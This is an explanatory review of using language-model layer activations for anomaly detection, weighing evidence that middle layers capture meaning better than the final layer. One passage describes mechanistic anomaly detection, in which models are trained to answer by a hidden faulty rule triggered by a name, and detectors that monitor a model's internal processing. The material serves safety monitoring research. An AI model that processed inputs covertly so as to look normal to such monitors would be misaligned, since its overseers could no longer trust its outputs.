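# Middle-layer activations for anomaly detection in language models

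## Layers, activations and anomaly detection

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. It does this in a series of stages called layers. Each layer passes the next one a list of numbers for every fragment of the text, and researchers call these lists activations. Anomaly detection is the older statistical task of finding new cases that do not fit a collection of normal ones.

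An activation-based anomaly detector records a model's activations on ordinary inputs and flags new inputs whose activations differ from these. A developer might use one to catch harmful prompts that nobody has catalogued yet, or to detect when a model reaches a normal-looking answer through an unusual process. The developer has to choose which layer's activations to use. Most detectors for text have used the last layer, a default that *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) calls unjustified, and some researchers have reported that layers near the middle work better. The usual explanation is that the middle layers represent what a text means, while the last ones mostly serve to predict the next word.

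### From a prompt to a probability

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model first splits it into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Each of these five common words is probably a single token, but a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take several. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

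From here on each token has a running vector of its own. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Their subject is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's stream into another's, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both write by addition:

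activation after layer k = activation after layer k−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands this sum back to the original embedding. The activation after layer 10, for example, is that embedding plus twenty vectors, two from each of the ten layers.

In the example, the stream at "is" starts out representing little more than the word "is". Attention can bring in "capital" and "France" from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network may supply the fact that connects them. In these models, attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's stream can draw on the entire prompt. Detectors therefore often use the last token's activation to represent the whole text.

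*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a one-line formula for the readout, the step after the last layer. The model rescales the final activation, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the next-token probabilities, and "Paris" should get a large share. Only the readout uses the final activation, whereas later layers still have to work with a middle-layer activation.

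*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats "representation" and "activation" as synonyms, and "hidden state" is another common term for the same thing. A "neuron activation", however, is a single number inside a feed-forward network. Most detectors use activations from the residual stream.

A layer number means little without the model's total number of layers. Dividing the number by the total gives the layer's relative depth, so layer 32 is at 50 per cent in a 64-layer model and 100 per cent in a 32-layer one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) illustrates its detector with layer 32 of a 64-layer model that has 52 billion parameters. "Middle layers" are those at roughly 30 to 70 per cent relative depth, or layers 20 to 44 in that model. Usage varies, so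 a percentage is safer than a name. Barez and colleagues, describing a tool that decodes activations into words, use "intermediate layers" for about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models.

### What a detector does

The developer begins with reference data, a set of examples of what is normal. Papers also call this in-distribution, trusted or clean data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference data are requests for ordinary help, and the task is to pick out harmful requests without using any to build the detector. Without changing the language model, the developer runs every reference example through it, saves the activation at the chosen layer, and summarises the saved activations, for instance by their centre and spread.

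The detector runs a new case through the same model, and a scoring rule measures how far the case's activation lies from the cloud. This distance is the anomaly score, and the detector flags any case whose score exceeds a threshold. A common rule is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from the centre by how much the reference data vary in each direction. The developer has no examples of anomalies and so must set the threshold from normal data alone. A common choice lets 95 per cent of the normal data pass and accepts the other 5 per cent as false alarms. Researchers call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection when the aim is only to decide whether an input comes from a different source than the reference data.

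Building a detector takes no anomalies, but testing one does. Suppose a test set holds five normal cases, with scores 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and four anomalies, with scores 3, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 4 flags one normal case in five. That share, 20 per cent, is the false positive rate. The same threshold catches three of the four anomalies, a true positive rate of 75 per cent. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

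| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% (2 of 5) | 100% (4 of 4) |
| 4 | 20% (1 of 5) | 75% (3 of 4) |
| 6.5 | 0% (0 of 5) | 50% (2 of 4) |

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the area equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting one half. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an anomaly and a normal case. The anomalies at 7 and 8 score higher than all five normal cases, the one at 5 scores higher than four, and the one at 3 scores higher than three and ties with another. The total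 is 5 + 5 + 4 + 3.5 = 17.5 out of 20, an AUROC of 0.875.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. If a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them anomalous, a detector that catches all 100 at a false positive rate of 5 per cent also flags about 50,000 normal requests, so only about one flag in 500 is genuine. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gave this warning about classes of very unequal size. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at which a detector catches 95 per cent of anomalies, or the share it catches at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. These figures are often more informative than AUROC for anyone running a detector.

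### Three things called anomalies

A text may differ from the reference data in its subject or its source. For example, an airline's booking assistant whose reference data are flight requests might receive a request for meal vouchers. The request is in ordinary English, and only its subject is new. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives this as an example of "semantic shift".

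A text can also have familiar content but unfamiliar wording or form, as when a system trained on news articles is given the same sort of news in tweets. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* calls this "background shift". It distinguishes semantic features, which help to predict the label the system is meant to assign, from background features, which carry no information about that label, so the distinction depends on the task. For a system that sorts reviews into positive and negative, a move from film reviews to book reviews therefore counts as background shift, though most people would call it a change of topic. Research on layers needs a different definition, in which a semantic feature is a property of activations that depends on what a text means and stays the same when its wording or language changes.

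Finally, a model may process a text in an unusual way even when the text's topic and form are normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) train models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contains the name Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so even the answer can look normal. The detector must flag the Bob cases using only Alice cases as reference data.

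This is called mechanistic anomaly detection, a name that goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents it as one approach to "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of finding out what a model has worked out internally when its output may not show it. ARC distinguishes it from searching for inputs that look odd in themselves, since a model may process a harmless input strangely or a bizarre one routinely.

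A change in topic, phrasing or the model's processing can shift an activation, because an activation depends on both the text and what the model has done with it so far. The anomaly score is a single number, so a high score alone is not enough to determine which of the three was responsible.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed linear probes as a way to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. Training a probe to detect harmful requests takes labelled examples of harmful and harmless ones. If the probe then does well on new texts,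 the activations at that layer contain information about the property in an accessible form. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information. A probe can also succeed by detecting something else that tends to accompany the property.

An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) give the main reason for wanting one, which is that new attacks and new categories of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on a fixed set of unsafe examples may generalise poorly to them. The drawback is that the detector has no information about which departures from normal matter. A probe trained to detect harm learns to ignore the language of a request, at least if its labelled examples vary in language. A detector trained only on harmless English requests may give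 a harmless question in Finnish as high an anomaly score as a dangerous one in English.

Some methods blur the boundary between probes and anomaly detectors by adding a few known anomalies to the reference data, a step called outlier exposure. The result is closer to a probe than to a pure anomaly detector. Probes are also relevant to the question of layers because they measure what a layer contains and indicate how well a detector might perform with labels.

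### The case for middle layers

The argument for reading the middle of a model consists of three claims, which are easy to run together:

1. Middle layers carry more semantic features than the final layer.
2. Detectors that read middle layers find anomalies better than detectors that read the final layer.
3. The extra semantic features are the reason why those detectors do better.

Middle layers may have more semantic features because the final activation is used only for the readout, so training should arrange it around the next token. A recipe and a legal threat may both continue with "the", and their activations might then be more alike at the end of the model than halfway through. But the residual stream is additive and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information that a layer writes stays in it unless a later layer removes it. The meaning of the text could therefore still be there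 at the end, mixed with much other information. In that case, "more semantic features" may only mean features that are easier to read out.

Published claims about which layers are best for detection differ in strength. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the middle layers of its large models perform best. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* makes the weaker claim that the last layer is rarely the best. A detector that performs best at 85 per cent depth would be consistent with the second claim but not the first. Finding the best layer by comparing AUROCs requires anomalous examples, which developers usually lack.

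The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because the other two could both be true without it. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* notes that networks are known to form different abstractions at different layers and calls its own observation consistent with that, but it doesn't show that abstraction causes the advantage. Middle-layer activations might instead form a cloud whose shape suits the scoring rule, or they might track a superficial property such as prompt length. Researchers can still test the claim. If meaning is what helps, the advantage of the middle layers should be large for the request for meal vouchers and small for the tweet, whose content is familiar. The claim predicts very little for the questions with Alice and Bob, since the two versions mean almost the same thing.

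## Measuring how well each layer captures meaning

To test the first claim, that middle layers carry more semantic features than the final layer, researchers need to score every layer. They usually turn each text into one vector per layer and measure how well the vectors work for tasks that depend on meaning. On most of these tasks, some earlier layer scores higher than the final one. Studies disagree about whether that layer is in the middle, and a final layer can score badly without having lost any meaning.

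### Turning activations into a score

A text of T tokens has T activations at each layer. Mean pooling averages them into one vector for the whole text, which researchers call a text embedding. It is different from the token embeddings that a model looks up before its first layer.

In a classification task, the researcher trains a small classifier on labelled embeddings and measures its accuracy on new ones. For example, the embeddings might represent messages to a bank, labelled by what the customer wants. In a clustering task, an algorithm groups the embeddings without using labels, and the score measures how well the groups match known topics. In a similarity task, the researcher computes the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of each pair of sentences and checks whether pairs with higher cosines also get higher similarity ratings from people. Clustering and similarity scores depend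 directly on distances and angles between embeddings, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore directions that don't help it classify.

Most studies of layers take their tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection. They commonly use 32 English tasks: ten for classification, nine for sentence similarity, six for clustering, four for reranking (sorting candidate texts by relevance to a query) and three for recognising pairs such as duplicate questions.

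### The curve over depth

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used these 32 tasks to score every layer of several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 are autoregressive transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. BERT, a bidirectional transformer, attends to the text on both sides of a token and is trained to fill in hidden words. Mamba is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running summary that it updates token by token. LLM2Vec is Llama 3 with bidirectional attention and some further training for embeddings.

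The average score peaks at an intermediate layer, often around mid-depth, and is lower at the final layer. The gain over the final layer ranges from 2 to 16 per cent. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer beats the last. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier version of the work, give averages for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks where the last layer is not the best |
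|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia 410M has 24 layers. If all 24 were equally good and only noise separated their scores, the last layer would still fail to score best on 23 out of 24 tasks on average, or 96 per cent. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores also inflates its average score a little. The size of the gap between the best and last layers matters more than this column, and so does replication.

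Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated the 32 tasks on larger autoregressive models. Scores peaked at 25 to 75 per cent of the model's depth, where they were 10 to 20 per cent higher than in early and late layers. The two papers share two authors, so the replication is not fully independent. *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (2025), from another group, reports that the best layers for text classification are in the middle-to-late range.

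The best layer depends on how one reads the activations, and for some methods it is the last. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues passed each layer's activations straight to the readout, next-token predictions improved all the way to the final layer. They also tested two methods on the same multiple-choice science questions. Answers were easiest to extract with a trained probe at 25 to 75 per cent depth, but answers decoded through the readout hardly improved before the halfway point and then kept improving up to the last layer.

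Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-depth peak to autoregressive training, partly because of a comparison with image models. Accuracy rises towards the final layer in four non-autoregressive image models (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), but peaks at intermediate layers in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as Pythia predicts the next token. The text results only partly fit this explanation, because an intermediate layer also outperforms the final layer in BERT, which is not autoregressive.

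### Entropy, curvature and invariance

Task scores require labelled data, so Skean and colleagues also computed seven measures that need none. The central one is prompt entropy, which describes how widely the tokens of a single text spread over different directions. Put the text's activations into the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of K give the squared length that the tokens have along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares that add up to 1:

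pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Prompt entropy is then

S(Z) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where a share of zero contributes nothing. This is the limit, as α approaches 1, of a more general formula, S_α(Z) = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …) / (1 − α). Two tokens are enough to show how it behaves:

| Two activations | Eigenvalues of K | Shares | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
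| Orthogonal: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Orthogonal, one of them long: (100, 0) and (0, 1) | 10,000 and 1 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | ≈ 0.001 |

Entropy is lowest when the vectors are parallel and highest when they are orthogonal and equal in length. In the third row, the two token vectors are orthogonal, but the entropy is almost zero because one is much longer than the other.

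Curvature treats the tokens of a text as points on a path. Let vₖ be the step from token k to token k+1. The measure is the average angle between consecutive steps:

C = (1 / (L − 2)) × the sum over k of arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖))

for a text of L tokens. A straight path has curvature 0, and a path that reverses direction at every token has curvature π. Skean and colleagues interpret high curvature as a sign of local, word-by-word features and low curvature as a sign of features that span the whole text.

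The invariance measures test whether a text's embedding stays nearly the same when the text changes slightly. DiME checks whether two altered copies of the same text are more alike than two random texts, InfoNCE is a loss that falls as matching copies become easier to pair up, and LiDAR measures how tightly the copies cluster. The alterations are spelling errors and split words, so that "The quick brown fox" becomes "The quDUk b rown fox". A layer's embeddings could be stable under such noise and still change a lot when the text is paraphrased, so these measures are weaker evidence of semantic features than invariance to rewording would be.

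All seven measures are strongly associated with task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M. DiME has the strongest association, and curvature and InfoNCE also do well. In BERT, the strongest associations are for LiDAR and the entropy of embeddings across many texts. These associations are measured by distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and does not show whether a measure rises or falls as task scores rise.

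Rank correlations for Pythia 410M are negative for every measure except InfoNCE. Lower entropy and smoother paths therefore go with better scores, as expected. But so do lower DiME and LiDAR, which by the paper's own definitions mean less invariance, and this fits poorly with the invariance explanation. Caution is also warranted because a model has only a few dozen layers and most of these quantities change gradually with depth. Any two curves that bend in the same region will correlate strongly, whether or not one explains the other.

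The evidence from 2024 is also mixed. Skean and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of intermediate layers in Llama 3 8B and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but none in Mamba2 8B. On a set of medical conversations, prompts fell into two groups in the middle layers of transformers, one with high entropy and one with low. Neither prompt length, semantic complexity, nor overlap with the training data explained the split.

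### Why entropy drops at mid-depth

In Pythia models, prompt entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the final layers. Skean and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck in which the model discards noise and keeps the important information. The drop deepens during training and is larger in larger models. The outputs of attention and the feed-forward network are only mildly compressed, and entropy falls sharply only after the layer adds them to the residual stream.

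Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the drop to a single token. Many models put a marker at the start of every text, and in the middle layers the activation of that first token can grow to thousands of times its usual length. The third row of the table above shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others and c = M/R, then the largest share p₁ is at least c/(c + 1). With c = 1,000, one direction accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the total, whatever the other activations are.

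They confirmed the cause by removing it. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long activation builds up in several stages, and the drop disappeared only when they blocked every stage.

This undermines the idea that low entropy measures abstraction. In an autoregressive model, the first token cannot use information from later tokens, so the marker's activation is the same for every text and carries no information about the text's meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that rearranging a model's normalisation steps can suppress these huge activations, which suggests that the size of the drop depends partly on engineering choices. Intermediate layers also beat the final layer in BERT, where entropy stays high throughout,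 and in Mamba, where the curve is fairly flat, so a good intermediate layer does not require a deep drop.

The long activation also distorts mean pooling. If the average includes the marker, every embedding contains the same very large vector divided by T, so the embeddings of short and long texts differ greatly regardless of content. An anomaly detector built on these averages could flag texts for their unusual length. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

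### Information spread over several layers

In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (ICML, 2026), Batra, Gumber and colleagues argue that useful information is spread unevenly across layers and that simple ways of combining layers do not recover it. If they are right, choosing one best layer leaves out some of that information.

LOES uses labelled examples to pick three or four layers. It first fits a linear predictor of the labels to each layer and picks the layer with the best score. It then adds layers one at a time, favouring those that correct the remaining errors. The score also rewards isotropy, meaning that a layer's variance is spread evenly over directions, and penalises layers that resemble ones already chosen. A linear classifier then takes the concatenated activations of the chosen layers as input.

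Batra and colleagues tested ModernBERT, a bidirectional model with 22 layers, on MTOP, a task of sorting requests to a voice assistant by domain:

| Layers that the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1% |
| Last four layers | 79.2% |
| Four random layers | 93.9% |
| Four layers chosen by LOES | 94.5% |

Adding more layers from the end of the model barely helps, but adding layers from elsewhere helps a great deal. Choosing those layers at random works almost as well as LOES, and in a separate comparison a classifier with access to all 22 layers scored 93.9 per cent, against 94.2 for LOES. The claim that simple combinations fail is therefore true of the last few layers, but not of every simple combination. Averaging did fail in a car-recognition task with the image model DINOv2, where a learned weighted average of all layers scored 49.6 per cent, compared with 49.4 for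 the last layer alone and 60.1 for three layers chosen by LOES. Keeping layers separate seems to matter more than choosing the best ones.

The best single layer also varies. When limited to one layer of ModernBERT for MTOP, LOES selected the fourth of 22 (18 per cent depth), which scored 92.5 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for the last layer in the same experiment. In BERT-base, the layer it selected scored 96.1 per cent, slightly below the last layer's 96.7 per cent. All the language models in these experiments are bidirectional, so the results provide little direct evidence about the autoregressive models behind most current assistants.

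Some evidence also comes from autoregressive models. *InnerThoughts* (2025) trained a small network to answer multiple-choice questions from the last token's activations at every layer. The network did considerably better on hard benchmarks than the language model's own output, which depends only on the final layer's activation.

### Pooling and geometry

A low score for the final layer can have three causes. The layer may have lost information about meaning, the pooling rule may have left it out, or it may be present in a form that cosines and distances do not measure. Only the first cause supports the claim that middle layers carry more semantic features.

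The pooling rule alone has a large effect on scores. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) compares three rules on 21 clustering datasets, using Llama 3.2 1B each time. Reading a marker at the end of the text scores 23.4 per cent, reading the last ordinary token 33.2 and mean pooling 45.8. These gaps are as large as most of the differences between layers. Any comparison of layers therefore depends on the pooling rule, so *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) pools each of its 31 models with the rule recommended for that model, where one exists.

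*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training does not prepare the last token's activation to summarise a sentence. One remedy is the PromptEOL method, which makes the next token a summary by prompting the model for the text's meaning in one word, then reads the activation at the end of the prompt. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested this kind of prompt on sentence similarity with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The second-to-last layer was the best or very close to it, and the last layer was still worse than the second-to-last.

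This control changes only the prompt and keeps the model's weights the same, so the late layers can evidently represent a sentence's meaning when the next token depends on it. A deficit remains only at the very end of the model, next to the readout.

*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) supports the same conclusion by pooling attention values, the vectors that attention copies from one token to another, instead of residual stream activations. In Llama 2, values from the first half of the layers gave an average score of 42.4 across several MTEB tasks, and values from all layers gave 50.1. The second half of the model therefore adds a good deal of useful information.

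A large component shared by embeddings can also hide their differences from a similarity task. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the task would treat them as nearly identical. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A trained classifier could have told the two embeddings apart without the subtraction, because the information was already there.

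Trained probes are therefore a useful control for geometry, and the final layer does much better with them. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in seven sizes of Qwen2.5, using 100,000 labels. The best layer was always 64 to 80 per cent of the way through the model. Moving from the last layer to the best one reduced the probe's error by 0.084 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) but by only 0.018 in the largest (72 billion). If the same holds for other properties, a developer would gain less from using an earlier layer in a large model than results from small models such as Pythia 410M suggest.

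*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool for a task. Middle-layer probes had a higher AUROC than last-layer probes in four of six models and a lower one in the other two. The gap was never larger than 0.03, so the last layer loses very little information about this property. A probe with access to every layer performed best in all six models.

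Two further results suggest that geometry accounts for part of the difference between layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared activations from different points within each layer of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. In all but one model, the best choice included activations taken after a normalisation step, which puts them on a common scale, and excluded the raw residual stream. When Batra and colleagues removed the isotropy and other geometric terms from LOES, its accuracy on MTOP fell from 95.9 to 90.6 per cent. Restoring the isotropy term alone brought it back to 95.9.

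Geometry matters more to an anomaly detector than to a probe, because a detector without labels may get nothing from a layer whose information is badly arranged, even if a probe does well there. The Mahalanobis distance removes some of the problems that affect cosine similarity, such as a large component shared by all activations, so a ranking of layers by MTEB score may not carry over to a detector that uses a different distance.

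### Results that favour later layers

Models built to produce embeddings are an exception, since their training usually targets the final layer. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) varied the layer that supplies activations for a token-by-token comparison of inputs. In jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer beat every other layer by more than 2.5 points. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, layer 20 of 28 came first, but only by 80.16 to 80.10. A weak final layer thus results from what the model learned to use it for, and training can remove the weakness.

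Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They scored the layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on MTEB, using mean pooling, and also tested two embedding models. In classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose at first, fell or stalled at about 40 to 60 per cent depth, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Clustering and reranking scores showed no such dip.

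Rizwan and colleagues also tested directly whether embeddings follow meaning or wording. Each test has a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares most of the sentence's words. For example, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" has the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and a distractor in which the motorcycle is outside. A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With mean pooling, the success rate often fell in the middle layers, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably.

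A probe for recovering each token's identity also does badly around mid-depth. The middle layers of these models therefore seem to lose detail about wording before they form a clean representation of meaning. The dip doesn't depend on the drop in entropy, because an embedding model with bidirectional attention shows a similar dip while its entropy stays roughly constant.

As in the results of Skean and colleagues, the last layer is often not the best, but the best layer is at a different depth. The two studies used different models and different selections of tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone tests the two explanations separately, a developer working with Llama 3.2 or Gemma 3 has little reason to assume that 50 per cent depth is a good default, and should compare it with layers at 70 to 95 per cent.

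## Testing whether middle layers represent concepts or wording

A layer can score well on embedding benchmarks by tracking vocabulary. Most customers who have lost a bank card use the words "lost" and "card", so a classifier could sort their messages by those words alone. To separate concepts from wording, researchers need texts that express the same meaning in different words, or texts that use the same words to mean different things.

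Such tests give fairly good evidence that language models use shared features across languages, and that these features are most prominent around the middle layers. The evidence that the final layer contains less information about meaning is much weaker.

### The same sentence in two languages

An English sentence and its Chinese translation share a meaning but almost no words, so comparing their activations helps test whether a layer represents concepts or wording. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations at every layer. To correct for similarity common to all activations at a layer, they subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were still more similar than this baseline,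 most clearly in the middle layers. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained mainly on English, Baichuan 2, trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

This is an easy test to pass. A random sentence usually differs from the original in topic, names and numbers, so a layer could pass by representing only a sentence's general topic. Rizwan and colleagues used distractors that share most of the original's words, and middle layers often failed to tell them apart. Middle layers may represent a sentence's topic better than its details, which would explain both results. The studies also pooled activations differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

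Another way to examine the middle of a model is to pass its activations straight to the readout, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did. This method is called the logit lens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The model had to supply the Chinese word for "flower". At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent. The largest version, with 80 layers, went through three phases:

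| Layers | Relative depth | Uncertainty about the next token | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 50% | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | low | Chinese |

A uniform guess over Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary would have an uncertainty of about 15 bits. The logit lens recovers almost nothing from the first half of the model. In later layers it shows the right word in the wrong language, and the correct language appears only near the end.

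Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that the English words for those concepts lie nearest because the model saw so much English in training. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English and back. They point out that the logit lens ignores any part of an activation that doesn't affect the readout, and that part seems to be large. They measured how far activations point towards the readout's token vectors, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100 per cent. Activations scored about 20 per cent until layer 70 and only 30 per cent at the end.

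Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When Baichuan 2 processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, the logit lens shows no clear intermediate language, but translations still have similar activations. The language that the logit lens reveals therefore depends on the training data, while similar activations for translations do not seem to require a dominant language.

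The logit lens is less useful than the cosine test for finding which layers represent concepts. It can only detect information in the format that the readout needs, which favours later layers. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, processed Chinese Wikipedia text, the logit lens gave English words a higher probability than Chinese ones from just after layer 17 until layer 31. The cosine test doesn't have this bias, so its mid-depth peak is better evidence of where the concepts are.

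Later work has broadly confirmed the pattern. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) reports that recent research has found shared computation in the middle layers and some language-specific structure at both ends of the model. It adds that making a model's representations of different languages more alike can remove information specific to one language or culture.

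But a feature can survive translation without representing meaning. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested four models on fifteen languages and found that they reuse the same mechanisms for grammar across languages. A feature that marks a word as the subject of its clause would pass a translation test, even though it doesn't indicate what the text is about.

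### Sums, code and sentence structure

Wu and colleagues also compared sums in digits with sums in words. The activations for "5+3" and "five plus three" were very similar, but simply matching digits to number words would give the same result. More interestingly, the activation for "5+3" was closer to that for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value. This may partly reflect the size of the numbers, since sums with equal values tend to contain numbers of similar size.

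In the early and middle layers, cosine similarity was much higher for exact translations than for other pairs, but the difference fell almost to zero by the final layer. This is one of the clearest cases where cosine similarity reflects shared meaning in earlier layers but not in the final one, though a trained probe might still recover that meaning there.

Wu and colleagues report no equivalent result for matched text and code. They considered pairing functions with their written specifications, but found the correspondence too abstract and inexact to produce similar activations. They used the logit lens instead. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 gave more probability to the English word "and" than to the code that came next. The final layers reversed this. The words "or" and "not" received less probability than "and", so the effect was not a general preference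 for English. The effect held on average across 6,923 commas.

The middle layers therefore predict something like the meaning of a list before they predict Python syntax. This is much weaker than representing a program and its description in similar ways, so a developer who fits a detector to English descriptions has no reason to expect it to classify equivalent code as normal.

Wu and colleagues' strictest test kept the words the same and changed the meaning. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that state who sold what to whom, then swapped the two names in the formula so that Evelyn became the seller. Across 2,233 such sentences, the correct formula was on average more similar to the sentence than the swapped one. Shuffling the parts of the formula gave the same trend, so word order was not responsible. BLOOM did little better than chance,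 which suggests that weaker models may not represent such details in this way.

### How many directions the activations vary in

Activations with 4,096 numbers could vary in 4,096 independent directions, but those produced by real texts vary in far fewer. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to describe where an activation lies relative to its neighbours. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space.

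One can estimate this number from distances between neighbours. Take an activation and measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows in proportion to r^d. When d is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. If the points are evenly spread in each small region, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a value x with probability x^(−d). The value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is then

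d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

for N activations. An average log μ of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used a more general version called GRIDE, which compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th, since distances to the very nearest neighbours may mostly reflect noise. They chose k from a range in which the estimate hardly changed. They applied GRIDE to the last-token activations of 20-token passages from three text collections, in five autoregressive models with 32 layers each.

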